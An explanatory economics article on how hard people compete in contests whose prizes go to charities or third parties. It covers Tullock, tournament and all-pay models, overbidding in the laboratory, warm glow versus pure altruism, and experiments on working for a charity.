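# How hard people compete when the prize goes to others and their reputation is at stake

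## How does a prize produce effort in a contest?

In economics, a contest is a situation in which people spend effort they cannot recover to raise their chance of winning a prize. Examples include firms racing for a patent and law firm associates hoping to make partner. The winner usually keeps the prize, but sometimes it goes to a charity, a child or some other third party, and the winner gets mainly the credit.

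Suppose that four researchers compete for a $10,000 prize for the best paper, and that the winner must give the money away. Each can spend anything from a weekend to several months on the paper, and the three who lose get nothing for their time. How hard they work depends on the effective prize, V, which is how much more a contestant values winning than losing, counting money, donations, satisfaction and reputation. A contestant may value a donated prize, which goes to a third party when the contestant wins, more or less than an own prize, which the winner keeps. Assume for now that all four value sending $10,000 to a charity as much as keeping it, and that the result affects nothing else they care about. V is then $10,000, and the standard theory applies unchanged.

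### Three models of who wins

Contest theorists rely on a few tractable models. *Financial Constraints and Multivariate Incomplete Information in the Mixture Model of Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2024) lists the main ones as the Tullock contest, the rank-order tournament and the all-pay auction. They differ in how effort affects the chance of winning, and so in how much luck can affect the outcome.

In the Tullock lottery contest, effort works like raffle tickets. A contestant's chance of winning equals their own effort divided by the total effort of all contestants. If three of the researchers each put in work worth $1,000 and the fourth puts in $2,000, the fourth wins with probability 2,000/5,000, or 40%. Luck plays a large part here, since the fourth researcher does twice as much as any rival and still loses more often than not.

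The rank-order tournament, which Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen introduced in 1981, has prizes that depend on who performed better and not on how much better. In its usual form a contestant's output is effort plus a random term, and the highest output wins. Giebe and Gürtler (2026), in *When is a contest "additive"?*, call the random term skill, but it can equally stand for luck, since not even the contestant knows it in advance. A little more effort pays only when it turns a narrow loss into a win, so the incentive depends on how often near-ties occur. With n identical contestants and a single prize V, each raises effort e until

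c′(e) = V (n − 1) ∫ F(x)ⁿ⁻² f(x)² dx,

where c′(e) is the cost of a little more effort, F(x) is the probability that a contestant's luck falls below x, and f is the corresponding density. The formula is easier to read in a special case. When luck is equally likely to land anywhere in a range of width w, the right-hand side comes to V/w. Double the range and the reward for extra effort halves, because effort decides the outcome less often.

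In the all-pay auction, performance depends only on effort, so whoever exerts the most wins for certain, and everybody bears the cost of their own effort. No predictable choice is stable, because if each researcher were sure to put in $2,000 of work, any one of them could take the prize with $2,001. In the symmetric equilibrium they therefore randomise, so that an effort of b beats all three rivals with probability b/V, where V is the $10,000 prize. Any effort up to V then has an expected payoff of V × b/V − b, which is zero. Each researcher wins a quarter of the time, for expected winnings of $2,500, so their average effort must also be $2,500, and the four together spend an average of $10,000, equal to the prize.

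Luck affects who wins a research prize, because judges will make errors in ranking four papers and a good idea may or may not turn up in a given month. The two models that include luck therefore look like the better guides for research prizes, with the all-pay auction as the extreme case with no luck.

### Effort and entry in the lottery contest

The lottery contest has the simplest solution. Let x be one researcher's effort, measured in dollars, and R the total effort of the rivals. The researcher's expected payoff is

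V × x/(x + R) − x.

An extra dollar of effort adds V × R/(x + R)² to the expected winnings, and the researcher stops when that falls to one dollar. If the n contestants are identical and indifferent to risk, they all settle on the same effort, so R = (n − 1)x. Put that into the condition and it becomes V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1, which gives

x = (n − 1)V/n².

Each then wins with probability 1/n, and the expected payoff is V/n − (n − 1)V/n² = V/n². These efforts form a Nash equilibrium, meaning no contestant can gain by changing their own effort while the others keep theirs. Sheremeta (2013) points out in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* that this equilibrium is the only one.

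When four researchers compete for $10,000, each puts in 3 × $10,000/16, or $1,875, of effort and can expect to come out $625 ahead. Their total effort is $7,500. If they all agreed to do almost nothing, each would still have a one-in-four chance of winning and could expect about $2,500. Tullock had lobbyists in mind and counted the difference as waste, but a funder who wants papers offers the prize to get that $7,500 of work.

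| Contestants | Effort each | Total effort | Expected payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,500 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| 3 | $2,222 | $6,667 | $1,111 |
| 4 | $1,875 | $7,500 | $625 |
| 5 | $1,600 | $8,000 | $400 |
| 10 | $900 | $9,000 | $100 |

In the lottery model, more rivals lower each person's effort, because a unit of effort adds less to the chance of winning when total effort is larger. Total effort still rises gradually towards V. More rivals do not lower individual effort in every contest. In the rank-order tournament with evenly spread luck, the reward for extra effort is V/w whether there are two contestants or ten, so people who enter work equally hard in either case.

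Researchers also decide whether to enter. A researcher joins only if the expected payoff exceeds the outside option, which is what they would gain, net of effort, from the best other use of their time. In the lottery contest, this means V/n² must exceed the outside option. Suppose the prize is $10,000 and the outside option is worth $300. A fifth researcher would join, since five contestants expect $400 each, but a sixth would stay out because the payoff would fall to $278. The prize needed to attract a given number of entrants grows with the square of that number, so a funder who wanted ten would have to offer more than 10² × $300, or $30,000.

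This assumes that people judge their chances correctly. In *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025) model contestants who overestimate how much their effort affects the result. More overconfidence always brings more entrants. It also makes contestants work harder when their overconfidence is low relative to the number of contestants, but past some point it makes them work less. Total effort can exceed the value of the prize, which never happens in the equilibrium above.

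### What people do in the laboratory

In the first laboratory test of the lottery contest, in 1989, Millner and Pratt had pairs of subjects bid for $8. In equilibrium, each would spend $2 on effort, but subjects spent significantly more on average, and individual bids varied a great deal. Economists call spending above equilibrium overbidding, and it has proved very hard to eliminate. Of the 30 studies that Sheremeta collected, 28 found significant overbidding, at rates from 10% to 256% above equilibrium, with a median of 72%. In several of the studies, the average subject lost money.

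Overbidding also grows with the number of contestants. In an experiment by Lim and colleagues, which Sheremeta describes, it was 30% with two contestants, 61% with four and 230% with nine. Those rates imply that each subject spent roughly a third of the prize's value at every group size, although the equilibrium share falls from 25% with two contestants to about 10% with nine. If the researchers in the example overbid at the rate for groups of four, each would do about $3,020 of work, for a total of about $12,100, and would on average end up about $520 worse off than if they had not competed.

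Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, is not very concerned that the predicted levels of effort are wrong, because most predictions about the direction of change hold up. That seems right for the size of the prize, but the figures from Lim and colleagues are a reason to doubt that individual effort falls much as the number of rivals grows.

Experience may reduce overbidding. Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, reanalyzed the same 30 studies and found overbidding about 45 percentage points higher in contests that subjects played only once than in repeated contests against changing opponents. A research prize offered only once looks more like the first type. But the estimate is uncertain because two earlier analyses of these data found no clear difference, all seven of the one-off observations come from the United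 States, and the regression weights every observation equally, regardless of how many subjects it covers.

Part of the overspending is error. Sheremeta reports a test in which groups of four competed for 120 units of experimental money, with an equilibrium effort of 22.5. Subjects who had 60 units to spend averaged 29.3, and subjects who had 40 averaged 21.0. Picking numbers at random would produce averages of 30 and 20. The similarity makes it harder to read the bids as considered choices, though a larger budget also makes subjects richer, and that alone might lead them to spend more.

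The other leading explanation is that people like to win. To measure this, Sheremeta let subjects play 30 rounds for 120 units and then asked them to bid once more for a prize of zero. They knew they would pay for their effort and receive nothing. More than 40% spent something anyway, and those who spent more on the zero prize had also tended to spend more on the real one (a correlation of 0.31). Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, repeated the test with 144 students and found that almost 60% spent something.

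That last number is slightly weaker evidence for the explanation than it appears. About 35% of the students chose an effort above 10 on a scale of 100, but another 23% chose 10 or less, which cost them at most two and a half cents. A confused subject would also bid on a prize worth nothing, so the task cannot fully separate a desire to win from a mistake. Still, the 15 students who bid the most for it exerted about 9 points more effort than the others in each of three contests for money, as one would expect if they cared about winning.

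If winning itself is worth W, the effective prize becomes V + W and effort rises in proportion. For this alone to explain the 61% overbidding among the four researchers, each would have to value winning at $6,100 on top of the prize. A fixed W would also raise effort by the same percentage in every group size, but Lim and colleagues found that overbidding rose from 30% to 230% as groups grew. Either people enjoy beating eight opponents much more than beating one, or error explains much of the overbidding in large groups. The taste for winning and error probably both contribute. The taste for winning matters more for donated prizes, because the winner still keeps the enjoyment of winning.

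### One prize or several

In the contests described so far, a single winner takes the whole prize. Cason and colleagues compared that arrangement with alternatives by having the same students compete in pairs in three contests, each for 100 units of experimental money. In one, the better performer took everything. In another, a lottery chose the winner, with odds proportional to performance. In the last, the two students split the money in proportion to performance. Each student's performance was their effort multiplied by a random number, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in half of the sessions and from 0 to 2 in the rest.

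| Prize rule | Equilibrium effort (less luck / more luck) | Observed effort | Observed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best performer takes all | 70.7 / 50.0 | 62.4 / 51.2 | 6.7 / 20.8 |
| Lottery | 34.6 / 31.1 | 51.3 / 46.1 | 19.7 / 25.8 |
| Proportional shares | 34.6 / 31.1 | 45.2 / 42.4 | 27.1 / 28.9 |

Students put in the most effort when only the best performer was paid, but they also came away with the least. For someone indifferent to risk, a 40% chance of 100 units is worth the same as 40 units for certain, so the lottery and the proportional split have the same equilibrium. In practice, students put in more effort under the lottery than under the proportional split.

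The first row shows no overbidding. Students' average effort almost matched the prediction when luck played a larger role and fell below it when luck played a smaller one. This is consistent with Sheremeta's observation that average effort in rank-order tournaments is usually close to the prediction, so the large overbidding in lottery experiments should not be assumed to occur in every contest. All six averages lie between 42 and 62, while the predictions range from 31 to 71. Cason and colleagues suspect that subjects drift towards the middle of the scale, which may also have affected these results. Individual choices varied widely under every rule, with standard deviations of 16 to 21 points.

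In that experiment, as in nearly all the lottery studies, "effort" was a number that subjects picked from a range. In a real-effort task, subjects do actual work, so their results also depend on ability. Freeman and Gelber (2010), in *Prize Structure and Information in Tournaments*, had 468 people solve paper mazes in groups of six. The first round paid a piece rate of 20 cents for each maze a person solved, however many the others solved. In the second round, each group shared $30 in one of three ways: $5 to everyone, $30 to the top scorer, or $15, $7, $5, $2 and $1 to the top five. Before the second round, half of the groups learned how all six members had done in the first.

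Among people who knew the ranking, the average was 15.6 mazes with equal pay of $5 each, 16.1 with one big prize and 18.6 with graded prizes. The gap between equal pay and the single prize is well within chance, so putting all the money on first place produced no detectable extra work. Those near the bottom could see that they had little hope and eased off. People who did not know the ranking did not give up, and for them the single prize (16.5) did as well as graded prizes (16.4) and clearly better than equal pay (12.9).

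Researchers in a small field often have a fair idea of who is likely to win, so they are closer to the informed groups. Sharper incentives also led to more false reporting. Participants reported their own scores, and among the informed, the number of mazes falsely claimed rose from 0.18 per person under equal pay to 0.46 with one prize and 0.51 with graded prizes.

In theory, the best way to split a purse depends on the contest. Several prizes can produce more effort than one when contestants differ in ability and the strain of working harder rises steeply enough, because people with no hope of first place still have something to work for. Even among identical contestants, the best split depends on how effort and luck combine, as Giebe and Gürtler show for luck that follows an exponential distribution. If output is effort plus luck, every split that gives last place nothing produces the same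 effort. If output is effort multiplied by luck, giving the whole purse to the winner produces the most effort. Research may be closer to the second case, because hours of work count for more when the idea is good, but nobody has measured this.

### A $30 bonus and the length of a working session

People who write a paper for a prize also choose how long to work on it, but most tournament experiments fix the working time or have participants state a number in place of real effort. *Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?* (Miller, Petrie and Segal, 2019) let workers choose how long to work. The study hired 236 undergraduates for $25 each, for what they thought would be an hour of research assistance, and seated them in rooms of four. The job was to tap coloured squares on a tablet, with a ten-second wait between screens, and most of the workers said they barely enjoyed it. On arrival,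 they learned that they would earn the full $25 for ten minutes of work and could leave whenever they stopped, but that the employer would like them to stay as long as they could, up to 40 minutes. In some rooms, the worker with the most points would also get $30.

With no bonus, people worked for 16 minutes on average, and 7% stayed for all 40 minutes. With the $30 prize, they worked for about 30 minutes on average, and 55% stayed to the end. Total effort, measured in taps, was 88% higher with the prize. Almost all of that increase came from staying longer, since workers without a bonus tapped only about 4% less often while they were at the tablet. The prize added 30% to the wage bill but made each minute of work less expensive: a minute cost 46% more in the rooms without the prize. Men stayed longer than women when $30 was at stake, but not under the other pay schemes.

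Competition may not explain this effort, however. In other rooms, Miller and colleagues paid every worker a piece rate of 3⅓ cents a point, chosen to cost the same per point as the tournament bonus. Those workers put in as much time as the ones competing for $30. The students seem to have responded to money that depended on output, whether or not they had to beat anyone for it. Because they heard about the bonus only after sitting down, the experiment doesn't show whether a prize would have attracted more students to take part.

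Halving the prize from $30 to $15 reduced effort less than the lottery model predicts. In that model effort is proportional to the prize, V, so the $15 prize should produce half as much extra work. The researchers estimated that it produced about 70% as much added working time, and they found no statistically significant difference between the two prizes. With about 15 rooms under each scheme, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. The 40-minute limit may also have hidden part of the difference, since more than half of the workers competing for $30 were still tapping when the program stopped them.

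## What changes in theory when the prize goes to someone else?

The example so far assumes that the four researchers value a $10,000 gift to charity as much as $10,000 of their own. Most people value it less, and how much they gain by winning also depends on where the money goes if they lose. So when the prize is donated, the effective prize is rarely the sum the sponsor announces. P denotes the effective prize for a contestant whose winnings go partly or wholly to others.

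### Building the effective prize

Suppose the winner keeps *m* dollars and the winner's charity receives *d* dollars. A contestant would give up *a* dollars of her own for each dollar that goes to her charity, and *b* dollars for each dollar that goes to a rival's charity. Winning may also give her a warm glow, the satisfaction of having done the good deed herself, which is worth *g*. Winning also leaves her with a better reputation than losing would, and that difference is worth *r*, which depends on who is watching and what they conclude from the result.

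If she spends x dollars of effort and wins with probability p, her expected payoff is

p(m + ad + g + r) + (1 − p)bd − x = bd + pP − x,

where

P = m + (a − b)d + g + r.

She gets the first term, bd, however hard she works, so it has no effect on her effort. The rest, pP − x, is the payoff from an ordinary contest for a prize of P. In the lottery contest, n identical contestants therefore each put in

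x = (n − 1)P/n².

P replaces V in the rank-order tournament and the all-pay auction for the same reason.

All of this comes from algebra on the standard model, not from experiments. In *Contests with Network Externalities*, Boosey and Brown prove the main step, that a contest in which a win affects every loser equally has the same equilibrium as an ordinary contest whose prize is the payoff from winning minus the payoff from losing. P also includes the taste for winning, W, but W is zero in the examples below.

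If the whole $10,000 goes to charity, m = 0 and d = $10,000. Suppose each of the four researchers plays for a different charity, and values a dollar given to their own charity at 30 cents and a dollar given to a rival's at 10 cents. Without warm glow or reputation, P is (0.3 − 0.1) × $10,000, or $2,000. Each researcher then puts in 3 × $2,000/16, or $375, of effort, a fifth of what they would put in for $10,000 to keep. If warm glow adds $500 and reputation adds $1,500, P doubles to $4,000 and effort doubles to $750.

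| What the four compete for | P | Effort each | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 to keep | $10,000 | $1,875 | $7,500 |
| $10,000 for one shared charity | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The same, plus $2,000 of glow and reputation | $2,000 | $375 | $1,500 |
| $10,000 for rival charities (a = 0.3, b = 0.1) | $2,000 | $375 | $1,500 |
| The same, plus $2,000 of glow and reputation | $4,000 | $750 | $3,000 |

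For most people a is below 1, since anyone who valued a dollar given to a charity more than a dollar of her own would already be giving her money away. But b can be negative. If the four researchers supported opposing political causes and disliked a gift to the other side as much as they liked one to their own (a = 0.3, b = −0.3), P would be $6,000 and each would put in $1,125. Donated prizes should produce the most effort when the contestants strongly dislike each other's charities.

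Fewer people also enter when P is smaller. The money goes to some charity even if a researcher stays out, so she gains only P/n² by entering. With the same $300 outside option, only two researchers would compete when P is $2,000 and three when it is $4,000, compared with five when the winner keeps a $10,000 prize. These numbers assume that losing in public harms a reputation no more than staying out does. If it does more harm, even fewer will enter.

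### When everyone plays for the same charity

In the second row of the table, all four play for the same charity, so a equals b and the donation drops out of P, whatever its size. Raising the donation from $10,000 to $1 million would not lead them to work an extra hour.

Even a purely altruistic researcher does best by making no effort, whatever the others do. She cares how much the charity receives, whoever caused it, and might value its money as much as her own. But the charity gets the $10,000 whoever wins, so her effort changes only whose name goes with the gift. Ordinary free-riding is a milder problem, because someone who skips a street clean-up leaves the street dirtier, whereas a contestant who stops trying for a shared charity does not reduce what the charity receives.

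This argument doesn't rule out warm glow, reputation or the taste for winning as reasons to compete. Economists also call warm glow action-oriented altruism, and pure altruism output-oriented altruism. *Pro-social Motivation and the Delivery of Social Services* (Francois and Vlassopoulos, 2008) reviews what the two imply for incentives. Both give people a reason to work harder in most jobs that serve a cause, because more work does more good. Of the two, only warm glow does so in a contest for a fixed donation. Losing pure altruism as a motive matters less if it does little to motivate people in the first place. *Disentangling the sources of pro-socially motivated effort* (Tonin, 2010) reports a single data-entry experiment, which found no extra effort from pure altruism, though women did work harder for the warm glow.

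The amount of warm glow that remains in a contest is less clear. By definition, the glow does not depend on the total the charity receives, so g should be the same whether or not the rivals play for the same cause. But a winner who knows that the charity would have received the $10,000 anyway may find it harder to feel responsible for the good deed. If so, g is smaller when rivals play for the same charity, which is when a funder most needs it.

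The formula assumes that only the winner feels the glow. If people feel good about working for the cause whether they win or lose, that satisfaction offsets part of their effort, so they work harder. With 20 cents of satisfaction for each dollar of work, researchers with a P of $2,000 would put in about $469 instead of $375. If people feel good just for having entered, more will enter but nobody will work harder.

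### Rules that restore the incentive

The simplest remedy is to let each contestant choose a charity, which makes a and b differ as long as the contestants choose different ones. Another is to let the winner keep part of the money. Cash counts in full toward P, so a prize of $2,000 to keep and $8,000 for a shared charity gives a P of $2,000, the same as $10,000 for the rival charities in the table. This assumes that the cash does not reduce g or r, for instance by making the winner look less generous.

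A sponsor who wants to keep a single charity and give away the whole sum can make the donation grow with what the contestants produce. Suppose another hour of work adds $100 to the donation. A pure altruist with a = 0.3 values that $100 at $30, so she keeps working until she would want more than $30 for another hour. The rule affects her in the same way as a piece rate paid to the charity. She does not care who wins, so the competition gives her no further reason to work.

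*Tournaments and Piece Rates Revisited* (Güth, Levínský and colleagues, 2016) analyses prizes that grow with the workers' joint output, in contests where the winner keeps the money. Two workers each produce their effort plus a random amount between 0 and 40, and an effort of x costs x²/2. If the worker with the higher output wins a fixed prize of 800, both choose an effort of 20. A prize of 8 times their joint output leads to the same effort but costs the employer only 640 on average, because working harder now raises both the chance of winning and the size of the prize. Getting the same effort with a piece rate would cost 1,600. In an experiment with 112 participants playing for their own money, workers' effort differed systematically from the predictions, but output-linked prizes were still the most profitable for employers.

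In the same model, if both workers' prizes go to one charity, neither cares who wins, and each works until the marginal cost of effort, x, equals 8a. With a = 0.3, effort is 2.4. Even with a = 1, it is only 8, compared with 20 when the winner keeps the prize, because the other 12 comes from wanting to win the money. So linking the donation to output restores a reason to work, but a much weaker one when the charity is shared.

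Under the other rule, a quality threshold, the charity gets nothing unless somebody's paper is good enough. Suppose $1,000 of work is certain to produce such a paper, and each of the four researchers values the $10,000 donation at $3,000. If the other three do nothing, the fourth gains $2,000 by writing the paper, but each would rather someone else did it. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. If the researchers cannot agree on who will do the work, the symmetric equilibrium has each of them write a paper with probability 0.31, which makes each indifferent between working and waiting. There is then a 23% chance that nobody writes one and the charity gets nothing. With two researchers the chance would be 11%, so adding researchers makes failure more likely.

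Even when the threshold works, one good paper is enough to release the money, and a pure altruist has no reason to write a second. A sponsor who wants four papers could require all four to pass. Each researcher's work would then be essential, so each would spend $1,000 to secure a donation worth $3,000 to them if they trusted the other three to write passing papers. Without that trust, nobody would start. Güth and colleagues' model does not cover thresholds, and these figures come only from the example's assumptions.

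### When a win helps or harms the losers

Many contests fall between those for a fully shared charity and those for a prize that benefits only the winner, because losers care somewhat about who wins. A new library most helps the neighbourhood that lobbied for it, but it also helps the ones next door. An exclusive licence can hurt the firms that compete most closely with the winner. Boosey and Brown model these cases as a network. When someone wins a prize of V, each contestant linked to the winner receives αV, where α lies between −1 and 1, and the other losers receive nothing.

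If everyone is linked to everyone else, losing is always worth αV, so the effective prize is V(1 − α). A positive α corresponds to rival charities that the contestants all like to some degree. As α approaches 1, the contest becomes more like one for a shared charity, and effort approaches zero. A negative α raises the effective prize above V, as with the opposing political causes.

The laboratory test involved 330 students at Florida State University in fixed groups of six. In each round, subjects could spend up to 800 tokens on a lottery contest for 500 tokens, worth $1.25. Depending on the condition, each loser linked to the winner lost 400 tokens, was unaffected by the win or gained 400. All subjects played under all three conditions, in an order that varied between sessions, and each group kept the same network throughout.

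| Position in the network | Win harms linked losers | No effect | Win helps linked losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked to everyone | 180 (125) | 123 (69) | 54 (14) |
| Circle, two links each | 169 (92) | 115 (69) | 103 (47) |
| Star, centre | 256 (207) | 161 (69) | 72 (0) |
| Star, outer positions | 179 (74) | 143 (69) | 126 (80) |

*Average tokens spent, with the equilibrium prediction in brackets. For the circle with helpful wins, the prediction is the symmetric equilibrium.*

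In the fully linked groups, the gap between winning and losing was 900, 500 or 100 tokens, and effort rose with the gap, as predicted. Subjects spent 56% less when a win helped the losers than when it had no effect on them, and all three differences in effort were statistically significant even though there were only ten such groups. This is the best evidence for the formula, since the prize stayed at 500 tokens and only the payoff from losing changed. But the beneficiaries were other students in the room, not a charity, and the sums were all small.

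Free-riding is clearer in the star network, where one player at the centre is linked to all five others, who have no links among themselves. In equilibrium, the centre player spends nothing if a rival's win gives her 20% of the prize or more. Her five rivals already spend 80% of V between them, so her first token has little effect on the outcome, and winning gains her only the part of the prize she would not have received anyway. With α at 0.8, where she should spend nothing, actual centre players spent 72 tokens, less than half of what they spent when a win had no effect on others. A researcher who liked all her rivals' charities, while they cared only about their own, would have the same reason to compete less.

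In the circle, where only two of the five rivals could help a given player, the positive effect did not significantly change effort over all 15 rounds, but it did reduce effort in the last six. The circle also has two other equilibria, in each of which every second player drops out and free-rides on two active neighbours. The groups rarely coordinated on either one.

Subjects again overbid in every row. In the fully linked groups they overspent by 55, 54 and 40 tokens. Because these amounts were fairly steady, overbidding was largest in percentage terms when the effective prize was smallest. A taste for winning worth about 390 tokens would account for the first two figures, but it is hard to reconcile with what the same subjects did when the prize was zero. *Contests with network-based externalities*, the companion paper by Boosey and Brown, reports that 78% of them spent nothing and another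 11% spent a single token. Those who spent nothing on the worthless prize had still averaged 175 tokens in the first ten rounds, two and a half times the equilibrium. Error probably explains much of the overbidding. Whatever the cause, a contest for a shared charity would probably still motivate people to do some work, though less than other contests would.

Some subjects may also have cared about the group. When wins helped linked losers, a win by the centre player of a star was worth 2,500 tokens to the group in total, while a win by anyone else was worth 900. Boosey and Brown suggest that concern for the group is one reason centre players kept spending when they should have stopped, and find some support for this in the data. A contestant who thought her charity did far more good than her rivals' would have the same motive. Her a would exceed her b, giving her a purely altruistic reason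 to win.

### When contestants want the finding itself

Researchers often care about the answer as well as the reward for finding it. Suppose each of the four values a solution at $8,000 whoever finds it, and at $2,000 more if they find it themselves. Winning is then worth $10,000 and losing to a rival is worth $8,000, so P is only $2,000 and each puts in $375 of effort. The more they care about the solution relative to the credit, the less reason they have to find it themselves.

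Milchtaich and Zahojay (2023), in *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest*, solve the two-person version, in which each contestant values the rival's win at a fraction s of their own. Effort falls by that same fraction. Two selfish contestants would each spend $2,500 competing for a $10,000 prize, and two who valued each other's win at half their own would each spend $1,250. At s = 1 neither spends anything. Sympathising with the rival's costs as well makes no difference, because neither contestant controls what the other spends. Shaffer (2006), in *Contests with interdependent preferences*, finds that effort falls even when only one side is altruistic.

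In Milchtaich and Zahojay's example, two lobbyists who each value the other's success half as much as their own compete less hard and end up with an average of $3,750 each, compared with $2,500 for selfish lobbyists. Milchtaich and Zahojay see this as a good outcome. A research funder would see it differently, because the effort saved is the work the prize was meant to produce.

Researchers can also learn from a rival's work, and the effect on effort depends on who can use it. Suppose two researchers compete for $10,000 and each dollar of a rival's work is worth 50 cents to the other. If both can use the other's work whatever the result, effort stays at $2,500 each, since the benefit does not depend on winning. If only the loser benefits, say because the winner publishes and the loser does not, the gap between winning and losing shrinks and effort falls to $2,222 each. Baye, Kovenock and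 de Vries (2007) solve a broad class of two-player contests with spillovers that depend on rank, including research races. Chowdhury (2010) shows that in the lottery contest, small changes in such spillovers can produce quite different effort.

In all these examples, somebody is certain to find the answer. When that is in doubt, effort also raises the chance that anyone finds it, so even a researcher with no interest in credit has a reason to work. If she values the solution at $8,000 and a month of her work would raise the chance of a discovery from 50% to 70%, that month is worth $1,600 to her. If so many others are working on the problem that her work would only raise the chance from 95% to 96%, the month is worth $80. Caring about the finding is therefore a stronger motive on neglected problems than on crowded ones, where most of the incentive has to come from credit and money.

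## Do people work harder for a charity than for their own pay?

The effective prize depends on how much a contestant values a dollar given to her charity and how much warm glow she gets from having earned it. Neither can be derived from theory, and the best evidence on both comes from experiments without a contest. In these experiments people work alone and nobody can lose, so a taste for winning can't explain why they work harder for a charity.

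### Low stakes and high stakes

People seem to work harder for a charity than for their own pay when little money is at stake, but not when the stakes are higher. In *Working for the "warm glow"* (Imas, 2014), participants squeezed a device that measures grip strength, and the payment depended on how hard they squeezed. The stake was either 5 cents or $2, and the money went either to the participant or to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. At 5 cents, people squeezed harder for the charity than for themselves. Raising the stake to $2 increased effort only among those working for themselves, and the difference between the two groups disappeared. When people could choose whom to work for, they picked the charity at low stakes and themselves at high stakes, so they seem to have anticipated how they would behave.

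Charness, Cobo-Reyes and Sánchez (2016), in *The effect of charitable giving on workers' performance*, tested the same idea with office work that people could walk away from, rather than a squeeze that lasts seconds. They paid 149 students in California 12 cents a record to copy data from an unrelated experiment into a spreadsheet for an hour, each alone in a room. The students then learned that they could go home or carry on for up to 30 minutes. Depending on the group, each extra record earned nothing, 2 cents or 8 cents, and the money went either to the student or to a charity the student picked from a list of four.

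| Pay for each extra record | Students who stayed | Extra records per student | Money earned per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% | 7 | $0 |
| 2 cents to the student | 40% | 15 | $0.31 |
| 2 cents to the charity | 73% | 48 | $0.96 |
| 8 cents to the student | 93% | 66 | $5.31 |
| 8 cents to the charity | 80% | 50 | $3.97 |

*Each row covers about 30 students, including those who left at once. The last column is the number of records multiplied by the rate.*

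Students did three times as much work for a charity as for themselves at 2 cents, but a quarter less at 8 cents. Both differences in output were statistically significant, although at 8 cents the difference in how many students stayed was not.

The students had entered about 130 records in the first hour, so 2 cents a record was worth roughly $2.60 an hour, and most of them chose to leave when the money was for themselves. Almost three-quarters stayed when the same rate went to a charity, even though the charity earned less than a dollar from each of them. Someone who cared only about the charity's income could have given it a dollar from the $15 or so she had just earned and gone home, so the students must have got something out of doing the work themselves. Charness and colleagues also cite an experiment by Brown and others in which people were keener to donate time and effort than money.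 An audience probably explains little of the result, since the students did not have to make their decision in front of the experimenter.

In the largest of these experiments, however, people worked harder for their own pay than for a charity. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort?*, recruited 9,861 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid each a flat $1 to press two keys in alternation for ten minutes. Workers scored a point for each pair of presses, and 18 groups of about 550 had different incentives to score more. Those who earned an extra 1 cent per 100 points for themselves scored 33% more than those who earned nothing extra, though the bonus came to only about 15 to 25 cents. Those who earned the same rate for the Red Cross scored 24–25% more, according to a summary of the results, Mapping Ignorance's *What motivates effort?*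 Workers who earned just 1 cent per 1,000 points for themselves did about as well as the Red Cross group, scoring 24% more than those who earned nothing extra.

The sums were as small as in the 2-cent groups in California, so their size alone does not explain the difference. The students had just been earning 12 cents a record, and 2 cents may have looked like a pay cut. People who do small jobs online for a living may also care more about pennies than students do. Charity seems to motivate people better than their own pay only when the pay is too low to interest them, and how low that is varies between groups of workers.

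### What a larger donation buys

In all three experiments, the size of the donation hardly affected how hard people worked. Quadrupling it raised the students' output from 48 extra records to 50. A tenfold increase in the donation to the Red Cross left the number of key presses almost unchanged, whereas a tenfold increase in the worker's own pay raised it by 7%.

Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2014), in *Corporate Philanthropy and Productivity*, found the same in a longer job. They had 320 students at the University of Southampton enter bibliographic records from their own computers, in four one-hour sessions over a week. Everyone received £20 for finishing, plus 2.5p for each correct record in the first session. One group stayed on that rate throughout, and another later earned 5p, 7.5p or 10p a record. The other students kept the 2.5p in the second and third sessions and also earned money for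 a charity of their choice. The charity received 5p, 10p or 15p a record for some of these students, and a flat £10 for others however much they did.

A donation raised productivity by 13% on average. Estimates for the four kinds of donation ranged from 9% to 17%, but Tonin and Vlassopoulos found no statistically significant differences between them. Tripling the students' own pay rate to 7.5p raised productivity by 14–17%.

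The lack of response to size is a clue to why people work for charities. In a simplified version of DellaVigna and Pope's model, let d be the donation per point and a the value that a worker puts on a dollar for the charity. Let w be the warm glow from scoring a point for the charity, however little that point is worth, and s any other reason to press the keys. The worker continues until the cost of scoring one more point, c′(e), equals

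s + w + ad.

A pure altruist has w = 0 and values the donation only through ad, which grows tenfold when the donation does. The size of the donation makes no difference to someone who works only for the warm glow, because a is then zero.

The key-pressing results allow a rough check of whether altruism alone explains how hard people worked for charity. If it did, a would be about 0.1, because a cent for the Red Cross produced about as much effort as a tenth of a cent for the worker. Ten cents for the Red Cross should then have worked as well as 1 cent for the worker, raising scores to 33% above the unpaid group's. Instead, scores were about 25% above the unpaid group's, much the same as with the 1-cent donation. The gap between 25% and 33% is close to the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect, so this one comparison doesn't settle the question. DellaVigna and Pope had asked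 208 academics to forecast the results, and on average they expected the larger donation to produce more effort. A meta-analysis in the same paper, based on 42 earlier papers about various incentives, correctly predicted similar effort at both rates.

In *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work*, DellaVigna, List and colleagues (2016) tested pure altruism more directly by telling workers how much their work was worth to the charity. They hired 446 people to prepare fundraising envelopes for charities in ten rounds of 20 minutes. In some rounds, a donor matched whatever the envelopes raised, which doubled their value. In others, the workers folded practice envelopes that nobody would use. At the same pay, workers prepared 3.5 (10%) more envelopes per round when the charity would use them than when nobody would. Doubling the envelopes' value added only 0.6 (1.6%), which could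 easily be chance.

A small response to the match is weak evidence on its own, because people cannot fold envelopes much faster whatever the reward. Replacing flat pay with 20 cents an envelope raised output by only 12%. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.1, so a 10% larger reward raises effort by about 1%. At that elasticity, a 10% rise in output over the practice rounds implies that working for the charity multiplied the total reward by about 2.6. If that came from pure altruism, doubling the charity's return should have multiplied the total by another 1.6 and raised output by about 5%. The actual rise was a third of that. When the researchers fitted a model with both motives, they estimated that all the weight was on warm glow and none on altruism.

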